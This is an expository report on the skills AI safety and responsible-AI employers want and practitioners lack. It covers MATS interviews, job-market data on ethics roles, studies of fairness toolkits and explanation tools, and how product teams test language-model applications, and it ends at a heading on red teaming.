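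Some jobs combine research and implementation. In 2026, Google DeepMind advertised for someone to design safety training for its Gemini models and take it from research to production. The successful applicant would also build evaluations of whether models were becoming safer in real use as well as on benchmarks. But this was a "senior staff" post with a salary of at least $262,000, not an entry-level job. The company also set up a team to use interpretability in production models, and described the ideal candidate as having experience of both machine learning engineering and interpretability research. A doctorate in interpretability could provide the research experience and perhaps some of the engineering experience.

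### The skills employers find missing

The main engineering gap identified in the MATS interviews was the ability to work in large codebases. Students usually write course projects from scratch and know every line, whereas a new engineer at a frontier laboratory has to change one part of a huge system that other people wrote, without breaking the rest. Employers had described a similar problem in MATS's 2024 interviews, and MATS warned in the resulting report that many developers who join such a company "risk drowning".

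Employers also wanted people who could match the effort they put into code to how long it would be needed. A script for a single experiment can be quick and ugly, but code that will run before every release needs tests, documentation and a design other people can understand. Academic training mostly rewards quick scripts, since a student gets credit for the result and often never opens the code again.

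Another gap was coordinating with other teams, which is related to explaining and escalating a finding but broader. An engineer might need to agree with three other teams on when to change a shared system, then explain why the change is late. Students can practise some of this in group projects, but they share a deadline and a grade, so they have fewer reasons to disagree than teams with different targets.

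These engineering gaps should be fairly easy to reduce. MATS suggests giving fellows access to a shared computing cluster and a large existing codebase, where they would submit changes for others to review. A university could do something similar with an open-source project. This would take staff time, and students would finish fewer projects of their own.

Research taste seems harder to teach. Employers described it as perhaps the most important missing skill, and wanted people who could choose promising questions, keep projects to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. They want this independence because supervisors are scarce, and an experienced researcher can mentor only a few juniors well. With more supervisors, the same applicants might be good enough to hire.

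Research taste is also hard for an employer to recognise. Some interviewees thought a three-month fellowship was too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Employers relied most on having worked with the applicant or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A student with good research taste may therefore never get to use it in a job, because nobody the employer trusts has seen it.

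### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS sorts safety researchers into three types, which yams (a username), Jones and colleagues described after 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024.

- Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one.
- Connectors link theory with experiments and come up with new research directions.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves but are most useful for managing people and projects, or for communicating.

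The same person can fit more than one type, especially after years of experience. Of the nine skills, iterators depend mostly on experimental design and engineering, and amplifiers on explaining findings and getting people to act on them. Connectors depend most on research taste, although good iterators develop it too.

In 2024, most employers wanted iterators. Safety teams at frontier laboratories needed people to run long lists of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff put amplifiers first because they needed managers. Few employers wanted connectors, because a typical small organisation already had a founder with a research vision and needed people to carry it out. One of the report's writers later commented that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors.

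These numbers don't measure how valuable each person is. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the team's most important hire, and that research engineers mattered more than the report suggested. An author replied that one manager makes it possible to hire five to ten iterators, so an employer can need managers badly without needing many of them. This is consistent with the job board, where 52.4% of the 349 leadership posts had the management tag and only 8.6% had the research tag.

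Asking existing organisations who they want to hire may also understate the need for connectors, because some connectors would start new organisations rather than fill vacancies. One reader compared asking them this to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

In late 2025, employers still wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. Demand for amplifiers was growing, particularly in policy work. The largest change was therefore in employers' predictions, on which the 2024 interviewees had disagreed. The 2025 report also describes connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is narrower than the 2024 definition. AI has since taken on more of laboratories' research, as employers expected, but that doesn't establish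 whether laboratories are hiring more connectors.

Redesigning a course around these forecasts would be risky. A student who starts a doctorate because employers want connectors will finish several years later, perhaps in a very different job market. Practice at choosing experiments is safer, because iterators and connectors both need it. In a comment, the 2025 report's author said that laboratories were already looking for iterators with exceptional research taste.

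### AI tools and junior staff

Employers in the 2025 interviews said that senior software engineers got far more out of AI agents than juniors did, because they could tell when the code was badly designed and explain how to fix it. They said juniors often accepted whatever the AI produced, and someone later had to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer junior staff for purely technical work within two to five years.

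The same thing could easily happen with an evaluation. Suppose an AI agent writes a program to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, and the program drops any conversation that takes too long without reporting it. If long conversations are the most likely to contain harmful answers, the chatbot will look safer than it is. An experienced tester would probably check how many conversations were missing, while a beginner might notice only that the program ran and produced a number.

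This is employers' opinion, and MATS gives no measurements to support it. Managers may remember a junior's bad code more vividly than a senior's. An employer that has cut junior hiring to save supervisors' time could find it convenient to blame AI. AI tools have also improved a lot since late 2025, so they may now catch more of the mistakes that juniors miss, or make mistakes that seniors miss too.

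An employer could help settle this by giving junior and senior engineers the same task, randomly assigning half of each group to use an AI agent, and having reviewers look for flaws without knowing who wrote the code. If employers are right, seniors should gain more from the agent than juniors. In the meantime, courses could easily give students an AI-written evaluation with a hidden flaw and ask them to find it.

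### How much safety knowledge an engineer needs

Employers seem to think that a good engineer can learn enough about AI safety fairly quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* reports answers from 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI. Several said that, except for technical research jobs, a short course or fellowship could provide enough background for someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience. Some recommended start-ups as a place to gain engineering experience, which suggests that they didn't expect safety training to provide it.

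BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, reports a similar view in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The hiring managers it spoke to wanted people who could lead work independently and cared about AI risk, but didn't insist on years in the field. Its profile of a good engineer includes having written high-quality code in a demanding workplace and being able to turn vague requirements into a working system.

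In research, by contrast, yams and colleagues report that someone from outside the field can need six months or more of extra training to run safety experiments, because the work requires deep specialist knowledge.

Employers could also be underestimating what engineers need to know about alignment. A slow program is easier to spot than an evaluation that measures the wrong thing, so a company may not notice what its staff don't know. An engineer with 30 hours of safety training could build a fast and reliable system that tests for the wrong harms.

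In the 80,000 Hours survey, the hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI, so the survey doesn't suggest that technical skills are the scarcest. Leaders may notice a missing chief of staff more than a missing engineer because the engineer would report to someone else. 80,000 Hours gives no response rate and doesn't say how many leaders gave each answer, so even the order of its recommendations is hard to interpret.

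Some of the organisations that interview employers also sell or promote a remedy. BlueDot ends its article by recommending its own free course, which it says employers see as a strong sign of motivation. Employers may see it that way, but that isn't evidence that the course teaches a useful skill. MATS recommends changes to fellowships in its report and closes by inviting donations to MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that much of the published evidence comes from MATS and a few others, which could bias it in ways that are hard to predict.

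This is a reason to be most sceptical of findings that help the organisation reporting them. MATS also reported that implementation roles are hard for fellows to get and that three months may be too short to judge a researcher. These findings are more believable because they don't help MATS promote its fellowship.

These employers were also all describing what they want, which may differ from how they hire. An employer who says that research taste matters most may still reject applicants over a coding test. It would help to compare the people an employer hired with those it turned down, then see which skills predicted good work a year later.

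### Whether ethics jobs are disappearing

AI safety employers are only part of the market. Deb Donig, a research fellow at the responsible technology organisation All Tech Is Human, has studied jobs in fairness, ethics and regulation. Donig says in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that ethics-focused posts fell from 58% of responsible technology jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, when technical posts in compliance and regulation made up 66%. Donig says the field has "largely evaporated".

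The number of ethics posts could have risen, fallen or stayed the same, because the figures are shares and the article gives no totals for either year. A share can fall because other kinds of job have grown. If the total number of responsible technology jobs had grown slightly more than sevenfold, the number of ethics posts would not have changed.

It is also unclear how Donig decided which posts were ethics-focused. The examples are AI ethicists, algorithmic auditors and diversity specialists. But another article by Donig, *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs*, classifies testing models for bias as technical work, and algorithmic auditors do that testing. Moving auditors from one category to the other would make ethics jobs seem to disappear even though people kept doing the same work.

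The two years may not be comparable either. In *Introducing the Responsible Technology Workforce Series*, Donig describes an analysis of more than 5,700 postings but doesn't say how many came from each year or where they appeared. According to Cal Poly Magazine, Donig and colleagues had earlier studied postings for jobs such as chief ethics officer. If the 2021 figure came from a search for ethical technology jobs, it would include many of them.

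Larger counts of job postings show growth, but they measure something different. In *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025) searched 4.46 million American postings for AI-related jobs. Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched AI postings in 22 countries.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiese and colleagues | 2018–2023 | AI postings that mention ethics or governance skills | About 6% to 10% |
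| Hiring Lab | 2019–2025 | AI postings with phrases such as "responsible AI" or "AI governance" | Almost 0 to 0.9% |
| Donig | 2021–2025 | Ethics-focused posts among responsible technology jobs | 58% to 8% |

The first two results end up about tenfold apart, mainly because they used different search terms. Wiese and colleagues included skills such as privacy law, which a data scientist at a bank might need without using the phrase "responsible AI". Their 6% and 10% also seem to apply to ethics and governance separately, since postings with either kind of skill made up about 14% of the total over the whole period.

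All three results could be correct. Companies may be hiring fewer ethics specialists as a share of the field while asking more of their other staff to know something about ethics or regulation. Hiring Lab's phrases include "AI governance", so the increase it found could come partly from the compliance jobs that Donig says have replaced ethics jobs. Countries with stricter AI laws didn't have more of these postings, so some of the increase could also come from companies looking after their reputation, as Hiring Lab suggests.

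If this is right, a graduate with a background in ethics is less likely to get a job that consists mainly of ethical analysis and more likely to use some of it in another job. Technical skills would help. Donig examined 847 AI postings from LinkedIn, Indeed and All Tech Is Human's own job board, and lists Python, model testing, bias detection, privacy methods and red teaming among the skills employers want for technical ethics jobs. For policy jobs, the skills include explaining technical ideas to executives. Donig doesn't say how many postings mentioned each skill, so we can't tell from the list which matter most.

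Donig's more unusual suggestion is to read a posting for signs of how much influence the job will have. An ethics job that requires no technical skills, reports to the marketing department and has no budget may involve writing guidelines that engineers can ignore. Better signs are a manager in engineering or product development and examples of products that the company changed for ethical reasons. The advice is sensible, but Donig gives no evidence that these signs predict what happens after someone takes the job, which people already in such jobs could check.

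## Interviews with responsible AI practitioners

People who do responsible AI work can describe the skills they use, rather than the ones employers say they want. Interviews since 2019 suggest that companies have made fairness testing, explanation and documentation much more routine, but that many of the people doing this work don't fully understand their tools. It is less clear whether they need better training or more time.

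### The 161 studies

Most of this evidence comes from Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, then searched four computer science databases for terms such as "fairness", "harm" and "red teaming". In broader databases such as PubMed, they checked the first 300 results of each search. They then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and August 2025 that used methods such as interviews or surveys to learn about AI work in industry.

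All nine reviewers had written papers that qualified for the review, so they were partly reviewing their own work. Five of them work at Microsoft Research, which originally developed one of the toolkits described below.

The 106 interview studies averaged about 27 participants, and the 28 surveys about 200. Very few researchers watched people at work or ran experiments. Nine papers included participants from Asia. Interviews can reveal why someone skipped a fairness test, but they are a poor way to find out how many people skip tests or whether those who run them do it well.

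The number of studies grew from 2 in 2019 to 49 in 2024. Most are about models that classify or predict, such as one that estimates whether a borrower will repay, so their findings may not apply to products built on language models.

The closest thing to a follow-up study is by Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 AI developers in 2020 and 2023. In the second round, they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is evidence about awareness, which can grow without skills improving.

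### How three practices changed

Fairness testing checks whether a system treats some groups systematically worse than others. In the early studies, many practitioners had never done it. Some had found bias by accident or brought it up in casual conversation, and some companies told staff to respond to scandals rather than look for problems. Since 2023, more practitioners have described established procedures. Some teams now consider bias when they first decide what a model should predict, and researchers who study users contribute examples of harm.

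Free toolkits such as Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 have made the work easier. Both calculate fairness metrics, which measure how differently a model treats groups, and include algorithms for reducing the differences. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) reports that AIF360 has more than 70 metrics and nine such algorithms. Fairlearn has a guide to which metrics suit which problems. IBM recommends AIF360 only for a narrow set of uses, such as allocating resources or assessing risk, where the groups to protect are well defined.

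Explaining a model's outputs has changed in a similar way. According to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), the aim is for users' expectations of a system to match how it behaves. The 22 practitioners interviewed for the paper mostly improvised their methods. More recent studies describe companies that set formal requirements for explanations because of regulation, clients' demands or their own policies.

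Two common tools for this are SHAP and LIME. SHAP takes the gap between one prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs. If the average applicant has a 20% predicted risk of default and this one has 35%, SHAP might attribute 12 percentage points to missed payments, 6 to a short job history and −3 to a high income. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, records how the model's predictions change, and fits a simple formula that imitates the model for similar applicants. Both describe the model, so neither can establish that a short job history causes people to default.

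Practitioners used to run these tools with the default settings. Some now adapt the explanations to show what matters most to a particular audience, which takes a better understanding of what the numbers mean.

Documentation was often missing or piecemeal before about 2022. In one field study, poor records of how a team had chosen its inputs and metrics made the results ambiguous and hard to explain. More companies now use model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for, how well it works for different groups and where people should not rely on it. Some teams also keep databases of failures that users report, and a few practitioners have performance targets that include documentation. But standards still differ between teams, it may be unclear who is responsible for a document, and a model can change faster than anyone updates its card.

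Some of this apparent progress may come from whom the researchers interviewed. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues deliberately recruited people who had never used a fairness toolkit, so we can't use their sample to estimate how common unfamiliarity with toolkits was. Among the studies that found well-developed testing procedures, one 2025 study interviewed specialists in AI fairness, whose employers are more likely than other companies to have a fairness test.

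Studies of finance, healthcare and human resources found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

### Running every fairness metric

Deng and colleagues report that more than 120 of the 161 studies found practitioners without enough expertise or training, even among those whose job included responsible AI. Fairness metrics are a common difficulty. In several studies from 2021 to 2025, people who wanted to use a toolkit could not distinguish basic measures such as disparate impact and equal opportunity.

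Suppose a school uses a model to decide who gets extra tutoring. Disparate impact compares how often the model selects members of each group. Equal opportunity compares how often it selects the people in each group who need tutoring. The two can disagree completely, as in this invented example:

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 100 | 100 |
| Students who need tutoring | 50 | 20 |
| Offers to students who need it | 40 | 16 |
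| Offers to students who don't | 10 | 4 |
| Offers as a share of all students | 50% | 20% |
| Share of students in need who get an offer | 80% | 80% |

The model is perfectly fair by equal opportunity but looks very unfair by disparate impact, because girls get offers at only 0.4 times the rate of boys. To make offers to half of the girls too, the school would need 30 more places, and at least 26 of them would go to girls who don't need tutoring.

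Equal opportunity therefore looks like the better metric, but only if the school's records of who needs help are accurate. If teachers overlook quiet girls who are struggling, the true number of girls who need help might be 40 rather than 20. The model's 20 offers to girls would then miss at least half of those in need, and disparate impact would have been the more useful warning. A toolkit can calculate both metrics, but someone who knows the school has to judge which one to trust.

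For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners about how they would build a model and deal with possible harms. According to Deng and colleagues, many of them applied every metric in their toolkit without understanding what each one measured, then used the metrics they picked to argue that the model was fair. With more than 70 metrics to choose from, practitioners could make almost any model look acceptable this way.

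Balayn and colleagues gave participants who were new to fairness toolkits a tutorial between two tasks, and compared them with people who already used one. Toolkits made participants more aware of fairness methods and more likely to use them, but did not affect how much they considered other harms or questioned whether anyone should build the system at all. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, since the newcomers had already done one task and discussed it before the tutorial.

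Participants' training and their employers' incentives also affected how they used the toolkits. The effect of training is some evidence that education matters, but people with different training can differ in many other ways.

Choosing a method to reduce unfairness takes similar knowledge. Some methods change how the model learns, while others adjust its decisions afterwards, for example by setting a different pass mark for each group. Balayn and colleagues note that different pass marks amount to direct discrimination, so an engineer who picks a method because it produces the best score could create a legal problem.

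### Deleting a sensitive attribute

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues gave 11 practitioners about 650 records from Portuguese secondary schools and asked them to build a model that would help teachers allocate tutoring. Participants who considered sex a sensitive attribute tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring that attribute.

Deleting gender from the data often fails because other information can reveal it. If 80% of the students who take a particular subject are girls, a model with enrollment data can treat any student who takes that subject much as it would treat a girl. Deleting gender can also make predictions worse if the signs that a student is struggling differ between boys and girls. Unless someone keeps a copy of the deleted column, nobody can test whether the model treats boys and girls differently.

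Removing the attribute isn't always a mistake. In finance, for example, companies face limits on how they can collect and use demographic data. But removing the attribute doesn't guarantee that a model is fair.

All the participants had encountered fairness problems at work, and they averaged three years of machine learning experience. At least six had a background in computer science or computer engineering. Neither a technical education nor experience with unfair systems reliably teaches people how to fix them, although the sample is far too small to estimate how often practitioners get this wrong.

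### Trusting a plot

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examines how data scientists use SHAP and another tool to find common problems in data and models. The other tool builds models that add up a separate effect for each input, so an analyst can plot the effect of age, for example, by itself. Kaur and colleagues observed and questioned 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more.

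According to Deng and colleagues, data scientists trusted plots they did not fully understand, which led them to explain away suspicious behaviour by the model. For example, if someone replaced every missing age with the average, 41, and the people with missing ages happened to be rich, a plot of predicted income against age could have a sharp spike at 41. An analyst might decide that careers peak at that age. The plot would accurately show the model's behaviour, and an analyst who asked why 40 and 42 looked so different from 41 would have found the error.

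Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 that found the same overconfidence, so better tools have not solved the problem. A good plot may even worsen it by making a bad explanation feel convincing.

### Lack of knowledge and lack of time

Deng and colleagues attribute these mistakes mainly to a lack of knowledge. But Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, whose study reported one of the mistakes, concluded that practitioners misused toolkits largely because their employers gave them too little time for fairness work. Their own study can't settle this, because the participants were beginners and had only about 30 minutes to explore two toolkits.

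Counting papers doesn't help much, because many mention both a lack of expertise and companies giving other AI work priority. Each appears in more than 120 of the 161 papers, so at least 81, about half, must mention both.

The mistakes probably have different causes. Someone who knows that deleting a column doesn't remove bias needs no extra time to avoid relying on that fix. But choosing a metric for the school could take several conversations with teachers, and a tight deadline might rule those out however much the engineer knows.

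There is some direct evidence that skills go unused. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said that short deadlines had limited them to superficial tests for bias, and that they could have done deeper analyses with more time. The lack of time seems to be worst at start-ups. These are practitioners' own explanations, though, and it is easier to tell an interviewer that you lacked time than that you didn't know what to do.

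An experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers could give practitioners the same flawed model, randomly assign half of them to take a lesson on fairness metrics, and separately assign half to work on the task for a day instead of an hour. If the lesson helped only those who had a day, for example, more training would achieve little at a company that allowed only an hour.

### Explaining findings to colleagues

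Technical staff often lack training in explaining a fairness test or a SHAP result to designers, managers and lawyers. A product manager who hears that a model has an "equal opportunity difference of 0.1" may not realise that, if 100 girls and 100 boys need tutoring, ten more girls than boys could miss out on it.

People from other backgrounds have the opposite problem. In interview studies from 2021 to 2024, many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to turn general goals into instructions that engineers could follow. Many said that skills from management or policy work didn't transfer directly to their teams' responsible AI problems. This is one of the clearest statements about transfer in the review, although it doesn't concern engineers' skills.

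Designers have also had to adapt their training. They traditionally test an idea by having a person secretly play the computer while a user tries it out. This works badly for AI because a person can't easily imitate a model's strange and unpredictable mistakes. For *Designing Responsible AI*, Wang, Madaio and colleagues (2023) interviewed user experience practitioners at a large technology company and found that they were developing new practices, such as writing prompts for a real model to look for possible harms. In Baldwin and Ford's terms, the practitioners were generalising an old skill to a new situation, mostly without a formal responsibility to do so.

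General-purpose checklists need adapting too. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how practitioners fit a fairness checklist to their own circumstances. Data scientists and product managers rewrote items and built them into their existing tools. In earlier studies, such checklists rarely became part of daily work. A student who has only filled in a checklist may not be ready to decide which items suit a new product.

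Many of the studies recommend that universities teach responsible AI within technical courses or train people to liaise between technical and non-technical staff. Some suggest expanding requirements engineering, the part of software design that works out what a system must do, to include fairness and transparency. These proposals are based on people's accounts of what was missing rather than on tests of whether such teaching helps.

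### How practitioners learned

For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (2024), Madaio, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 educators who had created training or other learning materials for people in industry. Few participants had learned about ethics in computer science courses. This was partly because some had studied other subjects, so the finding is only weak evidence about what computer science departments teach.

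Some practitioners had learned relevant ideas elsewhere, for example in medical ethics, design or philosophy of technology, or by working on data privacy for a city government. They found it difficult to apply this knowledge to AI. The study doesn't compare them with colleagues who had no such background, so we can't tell how much that background helped.

Most participants learned about responsible AI at work, and many taught themselves. One said, "everything I know about [R]AI, I just learned on the job". They watched company videos, took online courses, read books and research papers, and followed people on social media. Many worried about whether the material was reliable. They also needed to know the right search terms, since an employee who searches the company's website for "fairness" may miss material filed under "responsible AI". A university course could help by teaching the vocabulary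 and how to judge a source, even if its technical content soon went out of date.

The practitioners also learned from colleagues through conversations, reading groups and online chats. Some became the local expert while they were still learning, and several of the educators were practitioners who had started teaching because colleagues kept asking them questions. Learning this way spreads knowledge with few resources, but it could also spread mistakes. It also depends on colleagues who have time to help and a manager who doesn't shut the discussion down.

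The training materials concentrated on computational skills (comparing a model's performance across groups or provoking harmful outputs) and procedural ones (using toolkits and model cards and following the company's review process). Employees apparently found it harder to remember their company's principles. One educator said a colleague had found that employees claimed to know about the principles but couldn't name any.

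Someone can learn to run a fairness metric without learning when to use it, which may explain why practitioners have so much trouble with these metrics even though training concentrates on computation. Running a metric is also much easier to assess. A teacher can check automatically whether a student has calculated the share of people in need who received an offer, but there is no answer key for whether the school should trust its records of who needs help.

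Some educators worried about the effect of this emphasis. One had learners reproduce a method for removing gender bias from word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. The educator feared they would conclude "we can solve gender bias by just doing some linear algebra", but thought that without such training they might not care about the problem at all. This resembles Padiyath and colleagues' survey result that people who had taken an ethics course were slightly more likely to believe that computing can solve any problem.

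Participants wanted more practice at foreseeing harm, talking to colleagues with different values and justifying responsible AI work to managers. Educators generally thought live discussion in small groups was the best way to teach these skills. Their employers wanted training that large numbers of people could complete quickly and alone, so one educator had to fit an exercise into 45 minutes to an hour, and another considered a five-minute video. Learners often wanted quick instructions too, which some educators thought would encourage box-ticking. The educators may be right about discussion, but Madaio and colleagues did not test whether people trained that way do better work.

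The sample also leaves out people who studied AI ethics at university but never got to use it, who matter most for judging transfer. Madaio and colleagues recruited practitioners with some experience of responsible AI, mostly in the United States.

### Disagreement about the principle–practice gap

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people work out what privacy or fairness requires when they face a particular set of data, and that their profession affects what they notice. Researchers often describe a gap between a company's principles and what its engineers do, as when a company promises fairness and an engineer releases a model without testing it. That account suggests better training or stricter enforcement as the remedy. Do-Ngoc and Carmel consider it too simple because it assumes that people start with a finished principle and then fail to apply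 it.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems for combating human trafficking. Nearly everyone in that field wants to prevent exploitation, so a lack of moral commitment can't easily explain differences between the interviewees. The study found four points at which a concern can be lost.

- People may not notice the concern. When the researchers asked someone involved in investigations whether demographic data could lead to racial profiling, the person had little to add.
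- They may notice it but give something else priority. An investigator who used data from the dark web thought that finding victims mattered more than privacy.
- They may want to act but be unable to. A developer wanted to work closely with the future users of a tool for detecting forced labour, but the developer's fellowship provided no money, contacts or mandate to do so.
- They may act without lasting effect. Some tools stopped running after the staff who maintained them left.

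A course could help most directly with the first of these problems. It might help with the second by teaching people to explain and justify a trade-off, but it would do little about the last two.

The third and fourth points affect people who have the relevant skills. One interviewee with an academic background worked with police and border agencies, and objected to a system that would prioritise only women and children because men could then never count as highly vulnerable. The interviewee's alternative model was little used. This is close to a case where academic ethical analysis transferred to a job but did not change the product.

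Other concerns did change the product. One organisation built a chatbot for people who might be victims of abuse, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore required no account, had a button for leaving quickly and reset each conversation after two hours of inactivity. Another team considered collecting photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided that the risk to workers was too great. Testing the finished tool would not reveal that decision, so a study that judged engineers' ethical skills only by their products would miss good examples like this one.

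Time, experience of more than one kind of workplace, and a clear mandate seemed to help people act on their concerns. A researcher credited one team's careful fieldwork to the "luxury of time because we are in a research institute". A graduate who developed good habits in such a setting might lose them in a company that allows less time.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel disagree less with the usual view than their title suggests. They accept that concerns get lost before they reach a product, and Deng and colleagues also emphasise workplace conditions. The disagreement is over whether it makes sense to speak of a single gap with a single remedy.

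Their evidence is only suggestive, because they relied on what 14 people told them and did not watch anyone build a system. The case for the first point rests partly on a single short answer about profiling, which might reflect caution rather than a failure to notice the problem. The simpler account may also fit ordinary companies better, since a team that sells advertising has less reason than an anti-trafficking group to agree on an ethical purpose.

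## Interviews with teams building on language models

A team can check a prediction about loan repayment against what the borrower later did, but two good paragraphs from a language model may have hardly a word in common, so a product team has to decide what counts as a failure before it can count failures. Surveys record what worries such teams, but interviews reveal more about how they test. The interviews suggest that research training helps people design tests, but that researchers' standard test sets and metrics are of little help for a particular product. The most common complaint is that teams can't tell what to change after a bad result.

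### How product teams test

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 19 people between February and May 2025. Six had research roles, four were designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two marketers. Their products included a system that writes up clinical conversations, a voice assistant for cars and a chatbot for municipal services. Most were downstream developers, so unlike a frontier laboratory investigating its own model, they could change only the instructions and software around the model.

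The interviewers identified ten practices:

| Practice | People who described it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the product's field | 15 |
| Turning vague ideas of quality into things to check | 14 |
| Choosing metrics that are practical and easy to explain | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to test | 13 |
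| Trying the product out informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Turning one-off tests into reusable ones | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money for testing | 10 |
| Recording and sharing how they tested | 6 |

The interviews were open-ended, so people may use practices they didn't mention. It is still surprising that documentation came last, because anyone who has written a thesis methods section has practised it.

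A vibe check means using the product for a while and judging whether the answers seem right. One engineer called such checks "irreplaceable". They can be fairly systematic. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, asked whether each reply sounded like that character, and entered marks in a large spreadsheet. Another participant worked out why he liked or disliked things and turned his reasons into written criteria.

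Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary response to how language models behave, and that researchers should help teams do them better instead of replacing them. This is plausible for the start of a project, because nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't thought of. But the interviewers could not tell whether the checks caught the problems that users later met. Informal checks are also bad at finding rare failures. If 1% of conversations go wrong, someone who tries 50 has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures.

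Users and experts notice things that developers miss. In one team's sessions, users were delighted by behavior that technical staff saw as a bug. A thumbs-down button is less informative, because it doesn't show which of several ways an answer to a legal question went wrong. Experts can identify the problem, but they are expensive. *How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) describes a telemedicine non-profit, Intelehealth, where doctors used to review most of the AI's diagnoses and treatment recommendations. Intelehealth has begun to use model judges trained on those reviews, and it treats how much doctors edit or override the AI as a sign of quality. These changes are easy to track but ambiguous, since fewer edits could mean that the suggestions have improved or that busy doctors have stopped reading them closely.

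Standard metrics were much less useful to the teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed. Some people used public benchmarks to shortlist models, but nobody ran a full benchmark suite on a product, and one participant called them "bordering on useless" for that purpose. A few teams tried metrics from language research that count how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. "You can return these shoes" and "You can't return these shoes" share nearly all their words, so a shop using these metrics could give a wrong answer a high score.

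People in universities and companies also choose metrics for different reasons. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, whose participants worked on text generation and were mostly academics. Of those participants, 77% evaluated systems mainly to report results in papers, and 54% believed in using as many metrics as possible. The product teams preferred a few metrics that they could act on or explain. One team chose the F1 score because it gave colleagues a single number. However, F1 combines missed problems and false alarms, and a team usually needs to know which it has.

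Only three of the 19 used model judges. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher rate in a survey of people who build agents, which are systems where a language model uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. Of the 31 who answered a question about testing methods, 52% used model judges and 74% had people check the results. Both samples are small, and the studies differ in several ways. Pan and colleagues recruited partly at events about AI agents, and their survey offered a list of methods to tick. Both studies are over a year old, so model judges may well be more common now.

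Pan and colleagues also studied 20 agent systems in depth. The teams behind 15 of them had no formal benchmark and relied on methods such as comparing two versions with real users. Several teams began with a small set of questions and approved answers, then collected users' interactions and had experts help them extend the set. Every team that used a language model to judge outputs also had people review some of its decisions.

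### From a bad score to a fix

Seventeen of the 19 people in van der Maden and colleagues' study had trouble turning results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. One participant's team measured groundedness, which is whether the documents the product retrieved supported its answer. "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" she asked her colleagues. The best reply she got was that they would monitor trends, and nobody would say whether a bad enough score would make them withdraw the product.

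Wrong answers are hard to diagnose partly because a product has many components. For example, a company's chatbot might search internal documents to answer employees' questions. A wrong answer gets the same score whether the search found the wrong document, the document was out of date, the instructions told the model to be too brief, or the model misread a correct document.

Research training should help here, because finding the faulty part of a system takes experimental design. An engineer could take 50 questions the model answered wrongly, give it the correct document for each by hand and see how many it now gets right. If it gets 40 right, the document search is probably the main problem. The engineer should also rerun the 50 questions with nothing changed, because a language model's answers vary and some will be right by chance. Machine learning students do similar experiments when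 they remove one component of a system to see how much it contributes.

Van der Maden and colleagues likewise recommend changing one thing at a time. This is much better than changing everything at once, but it can lead to wrong conclusions when the parts interact. For example, longer instructions might help only once the search is better, so an engineer who tried each change separately would wrongly reject them. Testing changes in combination avoids this, but six changes have 64 combinations, so a team would have to choose which ones to test.

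Other results are hard to act on because they are vague. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team hadn't noticed this and took it seriously, but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's tone, the length of its answers or the character it was playing. Asking her to mark the sentences she disliked could have helped narrow this down, and people trained in interviewing or design are more likely to think of doing so than people trained only in machine learning.

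Sometimes a team knows enough to identify a problem, but the company doesn't act on it. A data scientist described reporting problems late in development and watching colleagues launch the product anyway, promising to deal with them later. Van der Maden and colleagues count this as part of the same gap, but the obstacle here is the work environment, which more training would not change.

Planning could prevent some of these problems. For each part of the product, van der Maden and colleagues suggest writing down the most likely failure, how the team would detect it and what it could adjust in response. They also suggest keeping notes on why answers failed, and one team said such notes had saved it weeks. The advice is sensible but untested, and it comes from participants' own accounts. The study lists participants' jobs but not their education, so it can't show whether those with research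 training were better at finding the causes of failures.

### Red teaming in universities and companies

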